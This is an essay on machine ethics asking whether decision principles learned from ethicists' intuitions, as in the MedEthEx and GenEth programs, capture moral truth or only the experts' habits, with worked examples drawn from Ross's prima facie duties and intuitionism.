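# Does a Decision Principle Learned from Expert Intuitions Model Ethics or the Experts' Habits?

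## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to follow it

A decision principle is a general rule for telling which of two actions is right when moral considerations conflict. Philosophers have usually looked for such principles by thinking hard about examples. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a computer program that found one by induction from ethicists' answers to a few medical cases. In each case, a health worker has recommended a treatment that would help a competent adult patient, and the patient has refused it. The worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind.

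In some cases the answer looks easy. A man refuses an antibiotic because his religion has long forbidden him medicines, and without it the infection will probably kill him. Anderson and colleagues hold that the worker should accept this because the decision is fully autonomous. The man understands his situation, nobody is pressing him, and he is not deciding out of pain or irrational fear. Another man, with incurable cancer, refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months in relatively little pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The worker should try again to change his mind. Both answers fit the program's rule, under which the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would mean either some harm to the patient or a severe loss of benefit.

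Suppose a hospital puts a thousand new refusals to a panel of ethicists, and the rule predicts the panel's answer every time. That would be an impressive result, but it would be hard to say whether the rule models ethics or the ethicists' habits.

### Three questions

The *descriptive* question is whether the rule accurately describes how the experts judge. The *evidential* question is whether its verdicts are evidence of what the health worker ought to do. The *metaphysical* question is whether there is more to being right than such verdicts, in which case the rule and the whole panel could be wrong together. The thousand correct predictions answer the descriptive question but not the other two.

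Anderson and colleagues mention that medicine has moved from a paternalistic model, in which the health worker knows best, towards one that gives the patient a more active role. Suppose a second panel of ethicists all held the older view. They would presumably want the worker to press the religious patient hard, since his life is at stake, and a rule induced from their answers would give the same advice. If that rule also predicted every answer its panel gave, both rules would describe their panels perfectly but give opposite advice about the same patient. Unless what is right varies with the panel, at least one of the rules is wrong, and their success at predicting their panels does not show which.

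Even if the first panel's verdicts are good evidence, it is still an open question what they are evidence of. When a rule predicts how radiologists will read a scan, a surgeon can check whether there is a tumour. It is much less clear that a rule predicting which sentences native English speakers will find acceptable could be checked in this way, because there may be no further fact about English that all of them could have missed. People who agree that ethicists are worth listening to can still disagree about whether moral verdicts are more like the radiologists' or the speakers'.

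A principle *reproduces* its judges if it predicts what they would say, whether or not they are right. It *tracks* moral truth if its verdicts match what is right because they are sensitive to what makes acts right. A rule of accepting a refusal whenever the patient has asked for a chaplain might get many religious refusals right without tracking moral truth, and it would go wrong when a confused and frightened patient asked for one. A principle can also track moral truth without reproducing its judges. If the panel grows tired on Friday afternoons and accepts refusals that it would have challenged on Monday, a rule that ignores the day of the week will mispredict some of Friday's answers and may be a better guide for that reason.

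A similar contrast appears in work on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) divide the field into mimetic and anchored alignment. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) note that "values" can mean either what people in fact prefer or ethical principles that someone could reasonably defend.

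It is easy to confuse the question of what experts judge to be right with the question of what is right. Anderson and colleagues describe the learning step as a way "to capture expert ethical opinion", which is a descriptive aim. But they also call the program's output the "ethically correct action" and explain this as the action "consistent with the system's training". Taken literally, this would mean that being correct is only a matter of fitting the examples. They probably do not mean this. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2009) argue against ethical relativism, the view that ethical dilemmas have no single correct answers. They think that bioethicists have reached a consensus on the correct answers to cases like these, though such a consensus is still a fact about what bioethicists believe.

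The American philosopher John Rawls, whose paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) gave the Andersons their method, was more guarded. He called the search for principles that match the verdicts of competent judges "an empirical inquiry". He thought such a match was a reason to accept a principle, and he listed three further tests for the principle to pass.

### Intuitions and considered judgements

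Such a principle is learned from intuitions. An intuition here is a judgement that something is right or wrong which seems true on reflection and which the judge has not inferred from other beliefs. It need not be quick. Rawls distinguished "intuitive" from "impulsive", and allowed that an intuitive judgement might follow a thorough inquiry into the facts, provided that the judge had not reached it by systematically applying an ethical principle. A bioethicist has an intuition if she thinks about the cancer patient for an hour and then simply finds it clear that the worker should try again, but not if she infers the answer from her hospital's code of conduct.

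A *considered judgement* is a moral judgement made confidently by someone who is calm and informed and has no stake in the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarises these conditions as having the ability, the opportunity and the desire to make the right decision. Considered judgements differ from intuitions, although writers often use the terms interchangeably. A considered judgement may rest on inference, and an intuition may come to someone who is upset or stands to gain.

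The conditions restrict the circumstances of a judgement but not its content, so someone can meet them all and still be badly and confidently mistaken. They exclude a doctor who earns a fee for every course of chemotherapy, but not a calm, well-informed and disinterested ethicist who grew up with medical paternalism and never doubted it.

### Prima facie duties

The medical dilemma is hard because more than one thing matters in it. The standard vocabulary for this comes from *The Right and the Good* (1930) by the British philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross objected to theories that reduce morality to a single duty, such as producing as much good as possible. He thought that promises, past wrongs, favours received and the needs of other people each give rise to separate duties, which can conflict. He called these *prima facie duties*, meaning duties that hold unless a stronger duty overrides them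 in the case at hand.

Ross's example is a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose. If breaking it would prevent a serious accident, one should break it. But the promise still counts, and Ross observes that the person still feels compunction and owes it to the friend to make up for the broken engagement somehow. He apologised for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that a closer look might dispel, whereas he meant an objective feature of the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains it as a consideration for or against an act, which one must weigh with all the others.

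Ross's provisional list has seven entries:

- fidelity, which covers promises
- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude
- justice
- beneficence, or doing good to others
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence, or not harming others, which he thought more binding than beneficence

The refusal dilemma involves beneficence, non-maleficence and respect for the patient's autonomy. Anderson and colleagues took these three principles from a well-known biomedical ethics textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress.

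Ross thought it was self-evident to a mature and attentive mind, like a mathematical axiom, that keeping a promise is prima facie right. But he thought that which duty prevails in a particular case is never self-evident and never follows from the general duties. It is a matter of "probable opinion", rather like an opinion about how beautiful a poem is overall, given its particular beauties and defects. This is a difficulty for a learned principle, meaning a decision principle that a program or a person has induced from judgements about particular cases. Such a principle is supposed to settle conflicts between duties, but Ross saw no rule for settling them, and he regarded the judgements it is learned from as less than knowledge.

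### Reflective equilibrium

If both the particular verdicts and the general rules are open to doubt, one can try to correct each in the light of the other. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described this in 1955 for logic, where people give up rules that allow inferences they cannot accept, and inferences that break rules they are unwilling to amend. Rawls had already compared ethics with inductive logic in his 1951 paper, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he gave the name *reflective equilibrium* to the state someone reaches by revising judgements and principles in the light of each other until they fit.

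In the refusal dilemma, an ethicist might start from the principle that a health worker should accept every refusal by a competent adult. The cancer patient is a competent adult, but accepting his refusal seems wrong to her. She can amend the principle so that it protects only fully autonomous refusals, or she can keep it and decide that her verdict came from a wish to see people treated. The method doesn't determine in advance whether she should revise the principle or reject the verdict.

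The equilibrium is *narrow* if she stops once her principle fits her initial judgements with minor adjustments. It is *wide* if she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, such as theories of what autonomy is or how fear affects choice. Wide equilibrium is very demanding, and Rawls doubted whether anyone could reach it.

### Realism, its denial, and the gap between "is" and "ought"

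*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. Ross, a strong realist, held that the moral order is "just as much part of the fundamental nature of the universe" as the structure that geometry and arithmetic describe. A realist thinks there is a fact about whether the worker should try again, and that even the most distinguished panel could get it wrong.

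*Anti-realism* is the denial of this. Some anti-realists think that no moral claim is true. Others think that moral claims can be true, but only in virtue of what people accept or would accept. *Constructivism*, the view that moral truths depend on what would win acceptance under a suitable procedure or from a suitable standpoint, counts as anti-realist on this definition. But a constructivist can still say that an actual panel got a case wrong, if the panel's thinking fell short of the procedure. So the Andersons' rejection of relativism does not make them realists, since a constructivist may also believe in single correct answers. Rawls tried to avoid the dispute in 1951. He wrote that whether moral knowledge is objective depends on whether there is a reasonable method for testing moral rules and decisions, not on whether "ideal value entities" exist.

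The last idea is the *is-ought gap*, which goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Descriptive statements report how things are, and normative statements concern what someone ought to do or what is good or bad. The gap is the lack of any valid argument from purely descriptive premises to a normative conclusion of the relevant kind. Kim and colleagues give "Many people find deception to be unethical" as an example of a descriptive statement and "Lying is unethical" as an example of a normative one. In the refusal dilemma, "The worker should try again" is normative because it gives advice, but "Bioethicists agree that the worker should try again" is descriptive because it reports what bioethicists think, even though it contains the word "should".

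One can close the gap by adding a premise, such as "health workers ought to do whatever bioethicists agree on", which makes the argument valid. But the new premise is itself normative, so somebody has to defend it. Kim and colleagues make the same point about the premise that machines ought to have human values no matter what. The gap concerns only what follows by logic. Logic alone does not decide whether the agreement of ethicists is *evidence* about what to do, in the way that a doctor's word is evidence of an illness.

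### Five answers

Philosophers have given at least five answers to the question of what a learned principle models. Intuitionists hold that experts' intuitions are evidence of moral facts, so a principle that fits them well is probably, to some degree, a model of what is right. Sceptics hold that the principle describes its judges and that its success in predicting them is no reason to think its verdicts true. Defenders of reflective equilibrium hold that a principle is justified by fitting with judgements and background theories after all of these have been open to revision, rather than by matching the initial verdicts. Constructivists hold that acceptance under a suitable procedure makes a moral claim true, so there is no independent moral fact that a principle reached in the right way could fail to match. Particularists hold that moral judgement does not depend on general principles and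 that no principle can fully capture it, so a learned principle would be at most a handy summary of some cases.

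## How a program learned a principle from ethicists' judgements

The Andersons' first attempt to compute ethics, a program called Jeremy, followed the utilitarianism of the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham and involved no learning. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person affected, and how likely this was. The program turned these estimates into numbers, multiplied each amount by its likelihood, added up the products and recommended the action with the highest total. Anderson and colleagues thought a machine could do this arithmetic at least as well as a person. But they also wanted an ethical theory to agree with expert ethicists' intuitions, and most ethicists think Bentham's theory doesn't, since it could permit killing one person to save five.

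So they turned to Ross's prima facie duties. Ross's theory has no rule for settling conflicts between these duties, and they hoped to extract one from ethicists' answers to particular cases. MedEthEx is the program that did this for cases where patients refuse treatment.

### From a refusal to three numbers

The worker can accept the refusal or try again. The ethicist scores each option on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. On non-maleficence, −2 means the action will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, −1 means some harm, and the positive scores mean the action will probably prevent harm. On beneficence, −2 means the other action would probably have improved the patient's quality of life significantly.

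Respect for autonomy takes only three of the five values. Trying again always scores −1, because it questions the patient's decision without forcing treatment on him. Accepting scores +2 if the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if she does not.

The program then subtracts one action's scores from the other's. In the case of the man who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds and will probably die without it, accepting his refusal scores −2 on non-maleficence, −2 on beneficence and +2 on autonomy. Trying again to persuade him scores +2, +2 and −1. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives −4, −4 and +3. MedEthEx uses only these three differences, so it treats any two refusals with the same differences as the same case.

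If the worker accepts the refusal, the patient may face no harm, some harm or severe harm, and may lose no benefit, some benefit or a great benefit. His decision is either fully autonomous or not. That makes only 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 such cases.

### The cases it learned from

The correct answers came from a discussion of similar refusals in the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's 1989 book on making decisions for other people, and from the project's own ethicist, whose views, according to Anderson and colleagues, reflect a general consensus. The table gives five training cases, with scores in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The last column shows the right action's scores minus the wrong action's.

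| Case | Accept | Try again | Right action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Religious refusal of an antibiotic that would prevent mild complications | −1, −1, +2 | +1, +1, −1 | Accept | −2, −2, +3 |
| 2. Religious refusal of an antibiotic for a probably fatal infection | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| 3. Refusal, because of false rumours, of a medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
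| 4. Refusal of chemotherapy by a man with incurable cancer who has convinced himself that he is healthy | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| 5. Refusal of simple, safe surgery by a man with a large facial growth who is resigned to being an outcast | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

Anderson and colleagues report four training cases, numbered 2 to 5 here. A conference paper on MedEthEx from the same year shows five, including case 1. Anderson and Anderson also use case 1 to explain the scoring, but they too count four training cases. The discrepancy does not matter, for a reason explained below.

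In cases 3 and 5 the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and no harm is at stake, yet the answers differ. The man who believes the rumours stands to lose very little, so the doctor should leave him alone. In the other case, the doctor thinks the man's refusal comes from depression and that surgery could vastly improve his life.

### Narrowing the rule

The program must learn a relation, written *supersedes(A1, A2)*, which is true when action A1 is ethically preferable to action A2. Each training case provides one positive example of this relation, and the program swaps the two actions to make a negative one. For example, if accepting supersedes trying again in the religious man's case, then trying again does not supersede accepting. Swapping the actions reverses the sign of every difference, so the negative example from case 2 is +4, +4, −3.

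The program learns by inductive logic programming, which *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) describes as the inductive construction of logical theories from examples and background knowledge. Here the theory is a list of clauses joined by "or". Each clause sets a minimum for each of the three differences between A1 and A2, and A1 supersedes A2 if the differences reach all three minimums in at least one clause. The finished list must cover every positive example and no negative ones.

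The program begins with the most general rule, under which every action supersedes every other. This rule covers all the positive examples, but also all the negative ones. The program then raises the minimums until the rule no longer covers the negative examples. If the rule no longer covers a positive example either, the program adds another clause to cover it.

We can work through the first steps by hand, raising each minimum no further than necessary. Δ is A1's score on a duty minus A2's. In cases 1 and 2 the positive examples have an autonomy difference of +3 and the negative examples have −3, so requiring Δautonomy ≥ −2 is enough. Under this rule the worker should accept every fully autonomous refusal. The rule can't decide what to do about refusals that are less than fully autonomous, because the autonomy difference is +2 for accepting and −2 for trying again. Both reach the minimum,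 so each action supersedes the other. This is to be expected, since the program has not yet been given a refusal of this kind.

Case 3 is the first of these. Its negative example has an autonomy difference of −2, so the minimum must rise to −1. Under the resulting rule, the worker should accept every refusal, whatever is at stake, because all three answers so far have been to accept. Only cases 4 and 5 require a rule under which the worker should sometimes try again.

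The final rule, as Anderson and colleagues print it, has four clauses. Leaving out minimums so low that every case reaches them, A1 supersedes A2 if any of these holds:

1. Δautonomy ≥ 3
2. Δnon-maleficence ≥ −1, Δbeneficence ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
3. Δnon-maleficence ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
4. Δbeneficence ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

An autonomy difference of 3 arises only from accepting a fully autonomous refusal, so under the first clause the worker should accept all such refusals. Under the second, she should accept a less autonomous refusal if no harm is at stake and the patient would lose at most some benefit. Under the other two, she should try again if a less autonomous refusal would lead to any harm or to the loss of a great benefit. Together the clauses amount to the Andersons' one-sentence rule for challenging refusals that are not fully autonomous. The Andersons believe nobody had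 stated this rule before, although it was implicit in what ethicists agreed on.

### The rule applied to all eighteen cases

The Andersons' papers do not set out the rule's verdicts case by case, but it is easy to work them out from the four clauses. The rule accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals. For the other nine it gives these verdicts:

| | No benefit at stake | Some benefit at stake | Great benefit at stake |
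|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm at stake** | Accept | Accept (case 3) | Try again (case 5) |
| **Some harm at stake** | Try again | Try again (case 4) | Try again |
| **Severe harm at stake** | Try again | Try again | Try again |

That makes eleven verdicts of "accept" and seven of "try again". No case gets both verdicts and none goes without one.

The size of the step from four or five answers to eighteen depends on how many of the other verdicts anyone who agreed to the training cases would also have had to give. The following analysis is not in the Andersons' papers, but it uses their assumption that doing better by a duty never counts against an action. It follows that if one action is preferable to another in some case, it is also preferable in any case where it compares at least as well on every duty. Anderson and colleagues call this a "commonsense inference".

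In case 2, both severe harm and a great loss of benefit are at stake, so the reasons against accepting the refusal could not be stronger. If the worker should accept even this refusal, she should also accept the other eight fully autonomous ones. Case 1 is one of those eight, so it adds nothing to case 2, and it makes no difference whether the program learned from four cases or five.

Among the less autonomous refusals, case 3 implies that the worker should accept when nothing is at stake. Cases 4 and 5 imply that she should try again in the three cases where the patient stands to lose more than he does in at least one of those two. The training cases and common sense thus settle sixteen of the eighteen verdicts, and a rule that gave a different verdict in any of those sixteen would be mistaken by the ethicists' own standards.

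In the two remaining cases, the patient's refusal is less autonomous, with some harm or severe harm at stake and no benefit. Under the learned rule, the correct action in both is to try again. This result comes from clause 3, which the program built to cover the cancer patient. He stood to lose some benefit as well as suffer some harm, but clause 3 has no effective minimum for beneficence. With a minimum of 1, the clause would have fitted the training cases equally well, but the rule would not have covered the two remaining cases. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the program left the minimum out because their implementation is biased towards restricting as few duties as possible. They also call the space that a clause covers beyond its training case "somewhat speculative", but are content to keep it until a contrary example turns up.

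### A rival rule

A different rule fits the same answers. Under this rule, the worker should accept every fully autonomous refusal. For other refusals, she should add the differences in non-maleficence and beneficence in favour of trying again, and try again if the sum is at least 4.

Under the rival rule, the worker should accept the refusals in cases 1 and 2 because they are fully autonomous. In case 3 the sum is 0 + 2 = 2, so she should accept. In cases 4 and 5 the sums are 2 + 2 = 4 and 0 + 4 = 4, so she should try again. All five verdicts are right. Over the eighteen cases, the rival rule's verdict differs from the learned rule's only once, where a refusal is less than fully autonomous and some harm but no benefit is at stake. The sum there is 2, so under the rival rule the worker should accept.

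For an example, suppose that a patient refuses a cream that would prevent a mild rash and do her no other good, because she has heard untrue rumours about it. On the learned rule the worker should try again, and on the rival rule she should let it go. (An ethicist might say that avoiding a rash also improves the patient's quality of life a little. The case would then have the same scores as the cancer patient's, and both rules would say to try again.)

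The difference between the two rules bears on a philosophical claim, though few hospitals would care much which rule they had. Anderson and colleagues say that their principle supports Ross's view that violations of non-maleficence should carry more weight than violations of beneficence. The rival rule gives the two duties equal weight. To tell whether harm matters more, we need to compare a small harm alone with a small loss of benefit alone. The ethicists judged a small loss of benefit in Case 3, but no training case involves a small harm by itself. The learned rule therefore gives harm more weight because of how the program generalises, and the training judgements alone do not support that extra weight.

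There may be other support for it. Anderson and Anderson report that the principle gives the correct answer in the fourteen cases outside the training set. If ethicists judged that the worker should try again in the disputed case, this would count against the rival rule. But the evidence for Ross's view would then be that further judgement, and neither paper describes a refusal where harm is at stake but no benefit is.

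Anderson and colleagues say that MedEthEx needs clauses because giving each duty a fixed weight could not capture the relationships between the duties. Given their scores, this is correct, and two of the training cases prove it. Let *a*, *n* and *b* be positive weights for autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence. Accepting in case 2 requires 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*). Trying again in case 4 requires 2(*n* + *b*) > 2*a*, and therefore 4(*n* + *b*) > 4*a*. Together these give 3*a* > 4*a*, so no positive weights satisfy both requirements.

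However, the proof depends on the scoring. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead of +2, weights of 4 for autonomy and 3 for each of the other duties would fit all five cases and give the same eighteen verdicts as the rival rule. The patients' stories don't show whether full autonomy should be worth one point more than partial autonomy, or five, so the apparent discovery about how duties combine may partly reflect the choice of scores.

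### GenEth and the car that might take over

MedEthEx started with its duties and scales already in place, whereas its successor, GenEth, builds them up in a dialogue with an ethicist. Anderson and Anderson (2014) present it in *GenEth* as a general tool for analysing ethical dilemmas, and a journal version, also cited as *GenEth*, followed in 2018. The program initially assumes only that actions have ethically relevant features, that a feature can be present or absent to some degree, and that there is a duty to maximise or minimise each one.

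Their worked example is about whether a car's automated system should take control from a driver who is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. The ethicist ends up with five features: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respect for the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. For each of six cases, the table gives the differences between the right action and the wrong one, with the features in that order.

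| Situation | Take control? | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object | No | 0, 0, +2, 0, 0 |
| 2. The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Yes | 0, +2, −2, 0, 0 |
| 3. The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | No | 0, 0, +2, −2, +2 |
| 4. There is a hay bale ahead and a vehicle close behind, and the driver starts to brake | Yes | +1, 0, −2, 0, +4 |
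| 5. The driver is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason | Yes | 0, 0, −2, +4, 0 |
| 6. There is a person ahead and the driver has not begun to brake | Yes | 0, 0, −2, 0, +2 |

The learning works as it did in MedEthEx, except that the list of features grows. For case 1, the ethicist names only the first three features, and the program needs a single condition, Δautonomy ≥ −1. That condition would also cover the negative example from case 2, in which the system leaves the weaving driver alone. So the program adds a minimum for staying in lane and creates a second clause, under which an action is preferable if it keeps the car in its lane better.

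Case 3 adds the speed limit and imminent harm. The existing rule gives the right answer, so it doesn't change. In case 4, the ethicist decides that the scales for collisions and harm are too short and extends them from ±1 to ±2. The program then needs a third clause.

After all six cases, one action is preferable to another if any of these holds:

- it does better at staying in lane
- it does better at preventing collisions
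- it does better at preventing imminent harm
- it does better at keeping to the speed limit and no worse at preventing imminent harm
- it does no worse on lane, autonomy, speed limit or imminent harm

The minimums are actually 1 and −1, which for whole-number scores mean "better" and, roughly, "no worse". Anderson and Anderson say the principle does not cover everything one might expect from such a car and that more cases would probably refine it.

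A driver might swerve out of her lane to avoid a pedestrian. If the system took control, it would steer back into the lane. Taking control is preferable under the first clause because it does better at staying in lane, but leaving her alone is preferable under the third because it does better at preventing imminent harm. When each action is preferable to the other, GenEth treats them as equally good. An ethicist would presumably say that the car should leave the driver alone. Entering this as a seventh case would make the program narrow the first clause, but someone would have to think of the case first.

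Another paper on the program, Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH*, uses a single duty to explain why such verdicts can only be provisional. Suppose the one known case has a difference of +2 on this duty, so its reversal has −2. The condition Δ ≥ −1 separates the two. It also covers a pair of actions that satisfy the duty equally well, and so wrongly makes each preferable to the other. The minimum rises to 1 only when the program receives that pair as a negative example. The Andersons still prefer generous conditions to the safer rule "Δ = 2", which would fit the known case but decide no others.

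### When two verdicts clash

If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, no rule based on those scores can give both verdicts. GenEth detects this contradiction and prompts the ethicist to resolve it. She can change one of the verdicts. If she stands by both, the cases must differ in some way the scores don't capture, and she must either add a feature that is present in only one of them or widen the scale of an existing feature.

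*GENETH* works through an example about a system that reminds patients to take their medicine and, when a patient refuses, must decide whether to notify an overseer. The system should notify in the first case, where the patient will come to harm without the medicine, but not in the second, where he would lose only a little comfort. The ethicist has so far mentioned only harm and benefit, so the program infers from the second verdict that there must be a duty to minimise benefit and prompts her to confirm this. She declines. That leaves no reason to prefer not notifying, so the program prompts her for one, and she adds respect for autonomy.

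The third case is like the second, except that the medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish. The ethicist says that the system should notify the overseer. If benefit is scored only as present or absent, this case has the same scores as the second, where her verdict was not to notify. She keeps both verdicts and adds a second degree to the benefit scale. In the fourth case the benefit is small again, but the patient does not respond to the reminder. She wants the overseer to know, which conflicts with her verdict in the second case. This time she adds a new feature, interaction with the patient.

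After the third case, the principle gives the same answers for the reminder system as MedEthEx's would. Anderson and Anderson treat this as a first validation of GenEth, because the program reached MedEthEx's principle without starting from that earlier system's duties and scales.

The example also bears on the rival rule. The first reminder case involves harm but no benefit, a combination missing from the MedEthEx training cases, and the ethicist says to notify. When only a small benefit is at stake, she says not to. At least in this dilemma, then, the greater weight of harm comes from the verdicts themselves. But the case specifies only that the patient "will be harmed", not how badly, and the harm scale has a single degree, so mild and severe harm get the same score. If the ethicist had then considered a trivial harm and said not to notify, that verdict would have conflicted with her first.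 She could have resolved the conflict by widening the harm scale, as she did for benefit, and the two duties might then have had equal weight.

Asking for a further distinction whenever verdicts conflict may reveal one that the ethicist drew without noticing. But a determined ethicist could always keep a verdict by naming another feature, which the program would turn into another duty. GenEth checks that the preferred action satisfies at least one duty better than the other action does, but it does not test whether a proposed feature is morally relevant. Whether this back-and-forth amounts to reflective equilibrium, as the Andersons think, depends on what else the ethicist is willing to revise.

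### What the ethicist supplies

It is tempting to picture ethicists giving verdicts and a program finding the ethics in them. In fact the ethicist supplies a good deal besides verdicts:

- the features that matter morally, and whether more or less of each is better
- the scores of both actions on every duty, and the range of each scale
- the cases themselves, chosen from those on which ethicists agree
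- the remedy when two cases clash

Much of the moral thinking goes into assigning the scores. Anderson and colleagues combine the intensity of an effect, its duration and the number of people affected into a single number. In GenEth, probability and timing also affect the scores but do not appear in the principle. So if an ethicist has to weigh a small risk of severe harm against the certainty of mild harm, she does it while assigning the scores, and the learned principle does not show how.

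The cancer patient's case shows how much can depend on this. Anderson and colleagues count his earlier death as some harm and his missed chance of a somewhat longer life as some loss of benefit, but these are arguably the same few months described twice. If the ethicist had counted the months only as a loss of benefit, his case would have had the same scores as the case of the man who believed the rumours about his medicine. The verdicts on the two men are opposite, so no rule could have fitted both. If she had counted the months only as harm, the cancer patient's case would have filled the gap in the training cases and directly supported the view that harm weighs more. Under either alternative, the patient, his circumstances and the verdict would be the same.

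Anderson and colleagues say that the program can learn a principle only to the extent that ethicists agree, and they chose medical ethics partly because ethicists agree more there than in other fields. Anderson and Anderson add that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. This is a sensible safety measure, but it also means that the training cases are the easy ones. Any guidance from a learned principle on a hard case is therefore extrapolated from easy cases, using the program's preference for simple clauses.

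The ethicists' influence continues after training. A health worker using MedEthEx answers questions about her patient, and the program converts her answers into scores using what ethicists have told its designers about the dilemma.

The program itself reverses the cases, searches for clauses that fit, points out contradictions and, in GenEth, prompts the ethicist for kinds of case it has not yet been given. An ethicist working alone could easily miss a contradiction between two of her verdicts, or forget to consider a patient who does not answer. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson says of building autonomous AI systems that "We can do better than model human behavior". MedEthEx and GenEth might improve on the ethicists who train them by being more consistent. But if all of those ethicists leave out the same consideration, the program cannot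 learn it from anywhere else.

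## The intuitionist case that experts' intuitions are evidence of moral facts

Intuitionists hold that when an act seems right to a thoughtful person on reflection, this is evidence that it is right. Ross called the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" the data of ethics, just as sense-perceptions are the data of a natural science. He thought a philosopher should not deny that promises bind just because morality would be simpler if they didn't.

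As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Ross expected some of the moral convictions of thoughtful people to turn out to be illusions, just as some perceptions do. But he would discard a conviction only if it clashed with others that stood up better to reflection.

### What Ross thought self-evident

Ross thought people learn their prima facie duties much as they learn arithmetic. A child notices that two matches and two matches make four matches, notices the same with balls, and eventually grasps that two and two make four. In the same way, someone sees that she has a prima facie duty to keep one promise, then another, and on reflection grasps the general duty. After that she no longer depends on the examples, just as someone who understands arithmetic doesn't need to check that the next two pairs of matches make four.

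MedEthEx also generalizes from cases, but its rule remains a guess that the next case could refute. It learns from overall verdicts about what to do. Ross called these verdicts "highly fallible", although he thought we have no better guide.

Ross may have claimed too little certainty for overall verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who can save a drowning child only by missing an appointment with a student. It seems about as certain that she should save the child as that promises bind at all. The Andersons can strengthen the intuitionist case by claiming the same certainty for their verdict about the man who refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he is healthy.

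A rule that ranks duties across cases goes further beyond Ross. He made only rough comparisons. For example, he thought one should keep a promise that would do 100 units of good even if breaking it would do 101 units for someone else, but he did not say how much good would justify breaking it. Schwind (2014) explains in *Moral Knowledge Without Justification?* that, on Ross's view, no algorithm could settle this because the strength of a duty varies with the context.

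MedEthEx's rule, by contrast, gives an exact answer in all eighteen cases. In the 2021 interview by Anderson and colleagues, Susan Anderson agrees with Ross that no duty is absolute, but within this one dilemma the rule lets no amount of harm or lost benefit outweigh a fully autonomous refusal.

Suppose a second cancer patient is just like the first, except that last week the worker promised him not to mention chemotherapy again. The promise counts against trying again, but none of the three scores reflects it. Ross thought that what someone ought to do depends on the whole nature of the act, so he would not expect any short list of scores to capture everything that matters. The Andersons could add fidelity as a fourth duty, as GenEth allows, but a follower of Ross would expect some later case to require a fifth.

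The Andersons go beyond Ross deliberately. Anderson and Anderson give the example of someone who has promised to clean her parents' gutters when a friend, to whom she owes a favour, rings to say that her car has broken down. Ross would have her rely on intuition. The Andersons object that people may have no intuition about such a conflict, or different ones, and that they tend to favour whichever duty suits them. (Here it might be the one that doesn't involve a ladder.)

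### Why an intuition might justify a belief

Robert Audi developed Ross's idea of self-evidence in *The Good in the Right* (2004). Roughly, a proposition is self-evident if it is true and understanding it adequately is enough to justify believing it. In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), Huemer gives the example that 2 is less than 3. Someone who understands this proposition needs no argument for it.

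A self-evident proposition need not be obvious. For example, anyone who has a first cousin has, or once had, an aunt or an uncle. Understanding this is enough to justify believing it, but a person might need a moment to see that it is true, and might even deny it at first. So utilitarians, who have thought hard about promises, do not refute Ross by denying that there is a basic duty to keep them. Perhaps they understand the claim well enough to be justified in believing it, but their theory keeps them from accepting it.

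But a utilitarian can say the same about Ross. Without an independent test of adequate understanding, Audi's account allows for disagreement but doesn't show who is right. Schwind argues that accounts like Audi's do not make a convincing case for self-evident moral knowledge. He suggests that people make moral judgements using a largely unconscious system of rules, much as they speak a language. A learned principle might then model that system well, but we would need a separate argument that the judgements the system produces are true.

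Audi's account is also more useful for general duties than for verdicts about patients. An ethicist can fully understand the claim that a doctor should press a patient again about surgery and still not know whether it is true, because she has yet to weigh the duties involved.

The American philosopher Michael Huemer's account covers such verdicts more easily. He thinks of an intuition as an intellectual appearance, in which a claim seems true to a person who thinks about it but has not yet reasoned about it. A claim can still seem true to someone who no longer believes it. For example, an axiom of early set theory held that for every well-formed description there is a set of exactly the things that fit it. The axiom still seems true to many people who know that it leads to a contradiction.

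In his 2005 book *Ethical Intuitionism*, Huemer defends *phenomenal conservatism*, the principle that if something seems true to a person, she has some justification for believing it as long as she has no reason to doubt it. The principle applies to sight and memory as well as ethics. He argues that its critics undermine themselves, since they reject it on the basis of what seems true to them.

There are two kinds of reason to doubt an intuition. Suppose it seems to an ethicist that the worker should try again with the cancer patient. A good argument that the dying have a right to their illusions would be a *rebutting* reason, because it supports the opposite verdict, that the worker should leave the patient alone. If she found that she always favours treatment after visiting her sick father, that would be an *undercutting* reason, because it would make her intuition less trustworthy without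 supporting the opposite verdict. Huemer accepts the is-ought gap, so he thinks that a rebutting reason must rest on other moral intuitions. But facts about psychology or history can be enough to undercut an intuition.

### From agreement to a true principle

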